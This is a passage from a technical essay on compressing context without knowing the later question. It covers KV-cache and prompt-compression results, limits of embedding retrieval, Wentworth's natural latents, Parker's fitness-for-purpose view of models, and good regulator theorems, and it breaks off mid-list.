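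Zhan and colleagues also tried to recover some of the loss with a method called ResKV. It uses part of the budget to store the average key, average value and number of members for each group of discarded entries, so that the group still receives about as much attention as its members would have. With a tenth of the cache and the question hidden, this raised Ada-KV's score from 36.26 to 38.62, about a quarter of the way back to 45.64. Each of these results comes from a single run.

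The losses were larger in *VarRate* (Esmat, Shah and Jannesari, 2026), which compared methods at a fifth of the cache on two question-answering tasks and one passage-retrieval task. SnapKV lost 13.0 points on Llama and 14.7 on Qwen when it had to compress without the question. The uncompressed models scored almost the same under both conditions, so the change in the prompt did not cause the drop.

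The VarRate paper attributes the drop to two things together: the method mispredicts which tokens will matter, and it deletes the ones it gets wrong. VarRate uses SnapKV's attention scores but deletes nothing. It describes most tokens by a list of at least 16 coefficients, like the leading terms of a series, and gives longer lists to tokens that receive more attention. When compressing without the question, VarRate lost only 3.5 points on Llama and 5.5 on Qwen.

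Keeping a trace of every token is not enough. When Esmat and colleagues gave all those tokens equally long lists, Llama scored 42.2 without the question, against 56.2 for VarRate and 59.9 for the full cache. Attention scores computed from text that does not contain the question are therefore still a good basis for deciding how much detail to keep about each token, though a poor one for deleting tokens.

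### Substitutes for the missing question

A compressor that needs queries but has none can use stand-ins. *KVzip* uses the text itself. The model reads the context a second time, as if repeating it, and the method keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention as it does so. A cache that allowed perfect repetition would be adequate for every question. A cache cut to a fifth of its full size doesn't guarantee this, but the entries that help most with repetition also turn out to help with many questions.

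In the comparison by Esmat and colleagues, KVzip scored 55.3 on Llama and 56.4 on Qwen without the question, compared with 56.2 and 51.8 for VarRate. Because KVzip reads the text a second time, it added 372% to the time the model needed to process a text of 16,000 tokens, compared with 44% for VarRate and 2% for SnapKV.

Estimating future queries statistically takes less compute but can perform badly. Expected Attention predicts them from the queries the model produced while processing the prompt. It averaged 29.5 over the two models, the lowest score in this comparison, against 43.6 for SnapKV. Esmat and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the question from the prompt, since the method normally bases its estimate on a prompt that contains it.

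A generic instruction can also guide compression. In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) appended a fixed request to divide the preceding text into unrelated parts and pick keywords for each. They used the attention from that request to choose which quarter of the cache to keep, and tested this on long conversations in which the model had to find a particular earlier passage. SGD-KV and HeadKV, the two methods in the table, give more of the budget to attention heads that did well in earlier diagnostic tests.

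| Method and length of conversation | Real question | No question | Generic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-KV, 8,000 tokens | 91.30 | 93.50 | 97.19 |
| SGD-KV, 128,000 tokens | 87.19 | 77.56 | 83.96 |
| SGD-KV, 1 million tokens | 34.16 | 33.20 | 32.24 |
| HeadKV, 8,000 tokens | 82.27 | 87.91 | 90.48 |
| HeadKV, 128,000 tokens | 74.81 | 52.62 | 57.13 |
| HeadKV, 1 million tokens | 28.90 | 20.38 | 23.10 |

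Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the question significantly reduces accuracy and that the instruction recovers much of the loss. Their figures support this at 128,000 tokens, where the instruction recovers two thirds of the loss for SGD-KV and a fifth for HeadKV. But at 8,000 tokens, both methods did better without the question than with it. Attention from the real question is evidently not always the best guide to what the model will need, so a compressor's result with the question visible is not an upper limit on what it can achieve.

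### Training on invented questions

*Cartridges*, a method from a group at Stanford, trains a small cache with a fixed number of keys and values for each document. The model first generates conversations about sections of the document. An optimiser then adjusts the cache, leaving the model unchanged, until the model predicts those conversations about as well from the cache as it does with the relevant section in its context. The generated conversations stand in for the unknown query distribution.

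*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a good cache for one collection of text takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the trained cache can be very small. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested caches with 0.1% to 20% as many entries as the original on research papers, patient records, stories and a translation task. On questions about the documents, trained caches did much better than methods that only select entries, especially at the smallest sizes.

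The tests also included questions unrelated to the documents. With a trained cache, the models scored lower on general knowledge and followed instructions less reliably, and their explanations sometimes cited the stored document as evidence for an unrelated answer. The full document also caused some interference, but less than the small cache that replaced it.

Unlike the losses in the other experiments, this one occurs because the trained cache disrupts an ability the model already has, not because the cache lacks information. A question about the planet Saturn needs nothing from a patient's medical record, and the model can answer it without a cache. The cache causes this disruption because every training conversation was about the document and the training objective did not penalise effects on other topics.

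Laguna and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to mix ordinary requests into the training conversations, using the answers the model gives without any document as targets. A 1% share helped considerably, and 5% removed most of the interference with little or no decline in performance on document questions. Much larger shares made the cache worse for answering document questions. The other is a router that compares each incoming question with the invented ones and removes the cache if none is similar. It kept the cache for over 90% of the questions about the document and removed it for over 90% of the others.

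Both remedies depend on examples of what users will ask, so a request that resembles neither the invented conversations nor the ordinary ones is still a risk.

### Limits for shortened prompts

Someone who uses a language model through a company's service usually has no access to its cache and can only shorten the text that goes in. In 2024 Alliot Nagle and colleagues worked out the theory of this case in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*. A compressor there is a rule p(m|x) for choosing a shorter prompt m to replace the original x. Let D(x,m) be the average loss of the model's answers when it sees m in place of x. The best compressor minimises

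Σ p(x) p(m|x) D(x,m)

subject to a limit on the average length of m. The objective and the limit are both linear in p(m|x), so the problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. Putting a price λ on each token splits it into separate choices. For every x, the compressor picks the m with the lowest D(x,m) + λ·length(m).

A query-agnostic compressor must make one choice that is good on average over the questions q, whereas a query-aware compressor can choose again for each question. Writing D(x,q,m) for the loss on a single question, the two are related by

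min over m of E[D(x,q,m) + λ·length(m)] ≥ E[min over m of (D(x,q,m) + λ·length(m))],

where both averages are over q. The difference between the two sides is the price of not knowing the question. It is zero if one short prompt happens to be the best for every question, and large if each question depends on a different part of the text.

Nagle and colleagues calculated the best possible performance of prompt compression for short binary strings and questions such as whether the number of ones is even. Methods that used the question did much better than those that did not, but the existing methods were far from this limit. A method that used the question and also varied the length of the shortened prompt came closer. An exact calculation is impractical for long documents because the number of possible short prompts grows exponentially with the length of the text.

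A compressor that has access to the question may fail to use it. In *Beyond Compressing Everything*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared systems that turn a text into a short series of vectors for a language model to read. They tested 32-fold compression on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. PISCO, which compresses without seeing the question, got 56.8% right. SeleCom and RAM, which read the question while compressing, got 34.5% and 19.4%. SeleCom's vectors for different questions about the same text were nearly identical, so the question had hardly influenced what it kept.

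Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their own system, CoMem, on several questions about each text and penalised it for producing similar vectors for different questions. It reached 62.0% on the same test. On MuSiQue, a harder test of the same kind, PISCO remained slightly ahead, with 27.3% against CoMem's 26.6%. The systems differed in training data and objectives, so these gaps do not isolate the value of seeing the question, but they suggest that training can matter more than whether the system sees the question.

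### Keeping the original within reach

Li and colleagues trained a compressor to work on any text. A small network replaces every 4, 8 or 16 tokens with one vector, without being given the question, and a larger language model takes the vectors as input. They trained the pair on nearly 400 billion tokens, partly by having the language model continue texts that contained compressed passages and partly by having it reproduce the compressed text word for word.

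The compressor also works on a model's own reasoning, where the unknown "question" is whatever a later step will need. The model replaced its older reasoning with vectors at a ratio of 16 to 1 while solving the 5,000 problems of the MATH test, keeping only the latest few hundred tokens in full. It solved 90.5% of the problems, compared with 92.5% when it kept everything. Its working context peaked at 4,135 tokens, whereas it reached the 32,768-token limit without compression. Mathematical reasoning may be a favourable case, since later steps often need an earlier result but not its derivation.

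Exact details are harder to preserve at this ratio. Li and colleagues gave the model a tool that returns the original text of any compressed segment of 1,024 tokens. The model reads the whole text in compressed form, then retrieves the segments that look relevant to the question. This substantially improved its accuracy in finding specific items hidden in long texts. As with *RefineKV*, the source stays available after the question arrives, so the INDEX bound does not apply and the vectors only have to identify the relevant segments.

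### Searching with fixed vectors

The same problem arises on a larger scale in search systems. Many of them convert each document into an *embedding*, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, long before anyone types a query. The system then converts the query into a vector too and ranks documents by the dot product of their embeddings with it. The embedding is a query-independent summary with an additional restriction, since the system can later use it only to compute dot products.

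In 2025 Orion Weller and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of dimensions in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Imagine a table of scores with one row per query and one column per document. If the vectors have d dimensions, the table's rank is at most d, because rank is the smallest number of dimensions from which dot products can produce a table. If every relevant document outranks every irrelevant one, each row has a threshold that separates them. Subtracting the thresholds raises the rank by at most one, and leaves a table that is positive for relevant documents and negative for the others. The *sign rank* of a pattern of pluses and minuses is the lowest rank of any table with those signs. Therefore

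d ≥ (sign rank of the relevance pattern) − 1.

Jürgen Forster proved that a pattern with N queries and N documents has a sign rank of at least √N if any two queries agree on exactly half of the documents. For such a pattern with 16.8 million of each, an embedding needs at least 4,095 dimensions to rank the documents correctly for every query, regardless of how it is trained.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short list of things a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents are relevant to each query, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of 46 documents. The best single-vector model ranked fewer than one in five of the relevant documents in its top 100. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, found more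 than nine in ten, and a model that keeps a separate vector for each token found just over half. The single-vector models still made many mistakes when the collection contained only those 46 documents.

The dimension bound does not explain these failures. For queries with two relevant documents, four dimensions are enough, whatever the size of the collection. Give each document a different number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents numbered a and b, use the query vector whose dot product with a document is

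a²b² − (t − a)²(t − b)².

This is possible because the expression expands to a weighted sum of t, t², t³ and t⁴. It reaches its maximum only at t = a and t = b, so the two right documents always come first.

The construction needs very precise numbers. If the 50,000 documents are numbered in order, the scores of a right and a wrong document can differ by as little as 1, while t⁴ reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸, so the arithmetic needs more than 60 bits. Embeddings normally use 16 or 32 bits per number. To see what is feasible in practice, Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly for the right answers, without using any text. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for every pair among about 250 million documents. The models in the test had up to 4,096 dimensions but failed on a set of 46 documents.

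Vectors also have enough room for this information. Recording which 50 of 2,000 possible things a person likes takes about 333 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The difficulty is training a network to encode the list in a form that a dot product can use. Weller and colleagues found that further training on similar lists and queries barely helped, although training on the test queries did. When the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents together with the 1,000 queries, it answered every query correctly.

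## Whether the world itself singles out a summary

All the methods so far need someone to say which queries matter. An engineer names a relevance variable, writes down a model with parameters, lists harmless changes or invents practice questions. John Wentworth has looked for a way to base this choice on the source itself. If a system has a summary that suits nearly everyone who deals with the system, engineers could build a compressor to look for that summary instead of guessing what people will ask.

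### From chosen queries to distant variables

Wentworth's first construction, in *What is Abstraction?*, keeps exactly the information needed to answer a set of queries. One objection is that any summary qualifies if the queries are chosen to fit it. For example, when someone tells a friend, "I'm going to play tennis," it is hard to say which queries the sentence helps answer, except by listing every statement whose probability changes when the friend hears it. The essay suggests that some large sets of queries all need roughly the same information, and that the system determines which sets these are, not the person asking.

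*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* replaces the chosen queries with distance. One divides the system into variables, decides which of them count as near one another, and looks for a function f that keeps everything a variable X₁ reveals about the far ones:

p(far variables | X₁) = p(far variables | f(X₁)).

By the minimal map argument, the smallest such summary is the distribution over the far variables given X₁. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because at that distance only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the last part of the trip knowing only which highway leads there and the approximate time of arrival. When someone types 4+3 into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor don't affect what appears on the screen, as long as they represent the same numbers.

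A stricter version of the condition covers planning as well as prediction. All the ways of setting X₁ that give the same f(X₁) must have the same effects far away. If the driver only has to reach the highway by noon, for example, any route through San Francisco will do. A reader of the essay pointed out a case where this fails. In a "row hammer" attack, a program accesses one row of computer memory so often that electric charge leaks and flips bits in the next row. Someone who knows only the numbers in memory, not the charges, cannot predict the result.

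Wentworth's *telephone theorem* explains why so little information survives over long distances. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, describes a series of nested layers around some part of the world, such that any influence going outwards has to pass through each layer in turn. Call the inner part X₀ and the layers L₁, L₂ and so on. By the data-processing inequality,

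I(X₀;L₁) ≥ I(X₀;L₂) ≥ I(X₀;L₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The information that each layer carries about the original never increases from one layer to the next and can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and the loss per layer approaches zero. Whatever information remains far out therefore passes from layer to layer almost perfectly. Suppose each layer copies a bit from the previous one and makes a mistake one time in ten. The first copy carries 0.53 bits about the original, the fifth 0.08 and the tenth 0.008. Only a bit that the layers copy without error survives a million steps. In a gas, collisions soon scramble the details of individual molecules, but they conserve the total energy and the number of particles.

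The information that survives can depend on the direction in which the layers extend. If a house has one antenna beaming a television show in one direction and another beaming the occupants' heart rates in a different direction, layers that extend one way preserve different information from layers that extend the other way. The theorem also describes an infinite limit, while people mostly use abstractions at moderate distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing next to the machine, but is lost in noise long before it could reach another galaxy. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* shifts the emphasis from distance to repetition. Any small patch of the gear's metal is enough to work out the gear's speed, which can then be used to predict how the other patches move.

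### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into theorems that need neither an infinite limit nor a measure of distance. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. The models agree on the probability of every pair of observations but may explain them with different *latents*, variables that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a latent that Bob can calculate from his own, whatever his model looks like.

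A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the two observables are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to determine it:

H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

A *natural latent* satisfies both. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, the gas's temperature is approximately a natural latent. Either region gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the state of one region gives almost no further information about the state of the other.

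The central theorem is that any mediating variable M determines any redundant variable R. Since R is redundant, one can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given M, the observables are independent, so the two calculated values are too. But these values are always equal, and two independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant. M therefore leaves no uncertainty about R.

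Bob can calculate Alice's natural latent from his own because hers is redundant and his mediates. No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each accounts for everything the two share. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from either one, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each can calculate the other's, and the two latents differ only in how they label their values.

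Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly. For two observables, the theorem then becomes

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The uncertainty that M leaves about R is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. The part of that uncertainty that X₁ would not resolve is at most H(R|X₁). The part that X₁ would resolve must come either from a dependence between X₁ and X₂ that M fails to explain, or from something about R that X₂ does not reveal. These two sources give the other two terms. Wentworth and Lorell note that their bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For a thousand rolls of a die, they recommend treating the first 500 as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

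Many systems have no useful natural latent. One example is a pair of fair bits that disagree one time in ten. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that the two share. The first bit, used as the latent, explains all of that information, but someone who sees only the second bit is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. An exact natural latent exists only when the observables always agree on the value of some function and are independent given that value.

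### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often. Carol could usually guess it from the second batch alone, because the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits.

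Their simplest bound counts this error twice and shows that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.041 bits.

The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent, because it explains only about one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The table compares the median with other candidates. The middle column gives the uncertainty about the latent after seeing only one batch, which is the second batch in the last two rows.

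| Latent | Uncertainty left by one batch (bits) | Shared information left unexplained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.9 |
| Bias, to within one of 10 equal ranges | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Bias, to within one of 100 equal ranges | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Exact bias | unlimited | 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Complete first batch | 722 | 0 |

The exact bias is a real number, and no finite number of flips can determine all its digits. Rounding it makes it easier to recover but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. The bias is therefore only approximately a natural latent, and someone has to decide how much of each error to accept. Longer batches ease this tradeoff because they determine the bias more precisely.

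The last column also limits the excess risk on later queries. Suppose that someone has replaced the first batch with a latent Λ, and W is any variable that depends on the first batch only through the second. Then

I(X₁;W|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

A forecast about the second batch that uses only which of 100 ranges the bias falls in is at most 0.01 bits worse than one that uses the full first batch. This holds for every query about the second batch, including ones nobody had thought of.

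The same guarantee does not hold for questions about detail within one batch. Someone who knows only the exact bias still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the fifth flip was heads. Knowing the bias is almost no help in determining whether the first batch contained an even number of heads. These details are missing from the latent because the other batch contains no trace of them. Similarly, a particular molecule in a gas cannot be located from the gas's temperature.

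Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific concepts. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are related, anyone with the new theory can calculate the old theory's natural latents. A scientist could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory. The check does not cover concepts that describe only one of the parts.

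### Choosing the parts

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Some critics of the programme think this brings back the choice that natural latents were supposed to remove. For example, suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, the side is redundant, because it can be determined from either position. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and their separation instead. The side can still be determined from the centre of mass but not from the separation, so it is no longer redundant, even though the system is the same.

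One reply is that physics favours some divisions over others. Influences pass between neighbouring places, and an eye or a camera receives light from particular places, not from mixtures of distant ones. The critics answer that a centre of mass is also a mixture of distant places, yet it is an ordinary quantity. Locality may rule out strange divisions, but it still leaves more than one reasonable division.

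Another objection is that the 2025 theorems, like the test for sufficiency, ignore limits on computing power. They guarantee that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but not that Bob can extract it in a reasonable time. When a commenter on *What is Abstraction?* raised the case of an encrypted summary, Wentworth replied that a version of the theory that accounted for limited computing power would probably exclude it.

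### Goals and senses

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is broader than these theorems. In Wentworth's account on AXRP, many kinds of agents will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these will mostly be the ones humans use, and they come from information that is relevant at a distance. Wentworth's evidence includes how quickly children learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and everything else, yet a child needs only one or two examples to learn what "apple" means. The child must already favour a tiny fraction of the possible concepts. This shows that humans share such a preference, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of agents, because humans also share the same kind of brain and senses.

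Soto (2024) argues the opposing case in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth. Soto says that pressure is a useful abstraction for people who care about large-scale patterns, but not for someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replies that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for that person. Collisions make the particle's motion chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements of the gas now, nobody can predict the particle's later position better than they could from these three quantities. Someone who wants a fine detail of that position, such as its tenth binary digit, can't predict it at all and so has no reason to keep any information about the gas.

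Soto objects that tracking pressure does not help either, because pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answers that people cannot track whatever they like, because they can only distinguish states that produce different observations. Soto then concludes, and Wentworth agrees, that abstractions depend on the observer after all, since an observer with different senses could distinguish different states and might need different summaries.

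Pressure, temperature and volume are an adequate summary of a gas when the observer's measurements are coarse and the forecast is for a much later time. Someone who could measure every molecule precisely and wanted to forecast the next nanosecond would need far more information. Similarly, an observer with a black-and-white camera has no use for the concept "blue", even when looking at the same scene as an observer with a colour camera.

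Wentworth's defence is that capable agents can overcome the limits of their senses and their current goals. People cannot see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. A player who learns the winning condition only late in a game benefits from collecting information and resources that would help under many conditions. Wentworth takes this idea from a repaired version of the good regulator theorem. Such agents would learn many abstractions and pick up others as needed. Soto finds this plausible but says the important question is how much the abstractions of different observers actually overlap.

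Observers with identical senses can still summarise the world differently if their goals differ. Suppose a board has 36 squares, each randomly black or white, and a player can change the colour of one square at a time. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If memory is too limited for a separate rule for every square, the first player will think in terms of top and bottom, and the second in terms of edge and middle. The theory of natural latents gives no reason to prefer either scheme, because the starting colours are independent and so different parts of the board share no information for a latent to explain.

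If two players share a board, each has a reason to learn the other's categories, because they help predict the other's moves. A defender of the view that the world singles out a summary could cite this, but the categories are worth learning only because the other player's goal has made them part of the environment.

A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* gives a more extreme example, in which two friends want to maximise the number of DNA sequences for which MD5, a standard scrambling formula, produces a prime number. They might call such sequences "ana" and the rest "kata", a distinction that matters to almost nobody else. Wentworth accepts that people can have such goals, but points out that writing DNA in its four-letter alphabet is useful for far more purposes, including this one. On this view, a summary is more natural the more goals it serves. Naturalness therefore still depends on a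 query class, here a collection of goals, and the size of that collection depends on how one counts goals.

### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker starts from the purpose instead of the system. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is good in general. She counts a model as adequate in a single case if using it achieves the purpose on that occasion, and as adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it in that way.

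Whether a model is adequate depends on the system it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. For example, a storm surge model may be adequate for predicting whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels on parts of the US coast within 48 hours, when used by trained forecasters with working computers in a climate like today's. If any of these factors changes, the same model may no longer be adequate.

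Parker's account covers failures that the information test misses. A summary can lose nothing about W and still be useless to someone who cannot interpret it, just as very accurate equations can be too complicated to explain anything to their readers. Conversely, a model with large errors may predict well if the errors cancel or the forecaster corrects them afterwards. The best representation can therefore depend on the rest of the procedure. Parker describes a simplification that is harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but magnifies the errors of another.

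Different models can also be adequate for the same purpose. To find out whether a drug relieves certain symptoms, one scientist may use mice and another a simulation of the drug's molecules, and both may get the right answer. This does not contradict the theorem on natural latents, because answering one question about a drug does not require a model that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common. But scientists build many models for such narrow purposes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those models to share a summary.

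Parker's standard may be too demanding, because evaluators can rarely check all five elements. The philosopher Joel Katzav raises this objection about climate models, which nobody can test directly against the distant future. He proposes asking only whether their results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes that scientists have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve than accurate prediction. She answers the objection that some scientists simply want an accurate representation by saying that this can be a purpose too. In *Model Evaluation*, a handbook chapter with the same main title, Parker (2024) lists accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity and fitness for purpose as rival ideas of what makes a model good.

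In Parker's terms, a natural latent is adequate for predicting one part of a system from another, for any user who can calculate with it. This purpose is unusually broad because it includes every question about the other part, but it is still a purpose. Because of the theorem, we don't have to list the questions, but we still have to decide which parts they will be about.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

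If the environment favours certain summaries, neural networks trained separately should learn similar ones. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several image-recognition networks with different designs developed similar detectors for edges and curves. These may be a special case, because edge detectors are close to what an engineer would design to encode images efficiently. Other units in the same kinds of network responded to a combination of unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

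In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To test it, they gave two networks the same items and checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. More capable vision networks agreed more with one another, and better language models given captions agreed more with vision networks given the corresponding pictures. But the score between language and vision networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge, which is a generous reading of that figure.

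Rishi Jha and colleagues tried a more demanding test in 2025. They trained a translator between the embeddings of different text models without showing it any text that both models had encoded. The translator had to match the two sets of embeddings from the overall arrangement of their vectors, and its output closely resembled the embeddings the second model would have produced. This would be impossible if the arrangements had little in common. But all the models had learned from human writing, so the result provides little evidence about agents with other senses.

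*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise the usual similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling the items. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Networks for images and text still agreed to a significant degree about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were.

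Some smaller experiments found clear differences between networks. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks. Networks can therefore perform equally well in training but respond differently to new questions.

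None of these experiments tests the theorem on natural latents directly. The theorem applies to models that make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world and fully explain the connection between them. Similarity scores don't show whether networks meet either condition. Shared data is also a simpler explanation for much of the agreement, because current networks learn mostly from photographs and texts that people chose to produce, and these reflect human senses and interests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the networks' sensors and goals in the same environment and see which variables the networks still had in common.

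## What an agent must know to serve many goals

On the board of black and white squares, what each player had to remember depended on how that player scored points. Several theorems make this dependence precise by showing what an agent must know about its environment if it does well at certain goals. An agent may need to know almost nothing to do well at a single goal, but it needs a detailed model of its environment to do well at a wide enough range of them.

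### What the good regulator theorem proves

A *regulator* is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Engineers often build a regulator with a model of the system it controls, and *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that every good regulator needs one.

In the proof, a regulator sees the system's state S and gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how much outcomes vary. Suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two responses with different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator may still pick at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant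 and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state. This makes R a function of S, which is all they mean by a model.

A function of S can be constant. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator and, by this definition, a model of where the hole is. A regulator that only copies the state it sees also qualifies. The entropy criterion also ignores which outcome the regulator produces, so a heater that kept a room at exactly 50 °C would pass.

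Wentworth extends the theorem to regulators that see only some data X about the state. If such a regulator maximises expected utility and has no needless variation, its response depends on X only through the posterior p(S|X). *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same for regulators that minimise entropy, a harder case because the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. Both results describe only the regulator's behaviour. It responds as if it had calculated the posterior, but a lookup table could do the same.

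Control engineers have a stronger version, the *internal model principle*. In the form that Thobani examines, each state of the environment must correspond to a different state of the controller, and the controller must be able to run on its own while regulation is perfect. The fixed putter fails these conditions, but Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets them. The spring has a different length for every height of the ground under the wheel, yet it predicts nothing about the ground ahead. Thobani holds that a model must make predictions about the system, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

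### Remembering for a game not yet chosen

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the claim by putting a delay between seeing and acting. An agent receives data X about a system in state S, stores a memory M, and then loses access to X. Later, it receives a message Y specifying which game it is playing, meaning the payoff of each action in each state, and must act on M and Y alone.

The theorem has four conditions. The agent plays every game optimally. The information arrives in two rounds, so the agent has to keep something from one round to the next. The memory M contains as little information as optimal play allows. The games are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors over S, the best action differs in at least one game. Wentworth proves that M is then equivalent to the posterior, meaning that two sets of data leave the agent in the same memory state exactly when they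 give the same p(S|X).

Suppose a weather instrument has four possible readings, after which the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Later, someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains. The agent should buy if the chance of rain is higher than the price in euros. If the price is always 0.50, the agent needs only two memory states, "buy" and "don't buy". If the price may also be 0.20 or 0.75, it needs four, one for each reading.

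| Chance of rain | Price 0.20 | Price 0.50 | Price 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy |
| 0.3 | buy | don't buy | don't buy |
| 0.6 | buy | buy | don't buy |
| 0.9 | buy | buy | buy |

No two rows are the same, so the agent now needs four memory states. If all readings are equally common, an agent that remembers only that the reading was 0.1 or 0.3 gives rain a 20% chance, so a ticket at 0.20 is worth exactly its price. The agent can no longer make the average profit of 0.10 that was available after a reading of 0.3.

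The general proof compares rows in the same way. Each row is a strategy that lists the best action in every game. If two sets of data give the same posterior, each game poses the same optimisation problem for both, so they have the same row (Wentworth assumes, for simplicity, that the best strategy is unique). A memory of minimal size therefore doesn't distinguish them. If the posteriors differ, the fourth condition guarantees a game in which the rows differ, so the memory has to distinguish them.

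The memory states are only labels, so an observer would have to look for the probability of rain in the rule that turns a label and a price into an action. The observer would need more than these three prices to find the exact number. The table would be the same if the second reading meant a 40% chance of rain instead of 30%, because any probability between 20% and 50% gives the same row.

The conditions also show when an agent doesn't need a posterior. A thermostat that can read its thermometer again doesn't have to store the last reading. An agent with unlimited storage could keep all of X and do its calculations later. Every game in the example is about rain, so the agent has no reason to remember anything about the wind.

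### Reading transition probabilities off a policy

Wentworth's theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps and allows them to fail sometimes.

The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These *transition probabilities* never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model approximates the whole table of transition probabilities.

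A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's *policy* is the rule that chooses the next action based on the goal and the history so far. An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve.

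Some of these goals are bets in disguise. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- start with action a, then try the transition 25 times and reach s′ at most k times;
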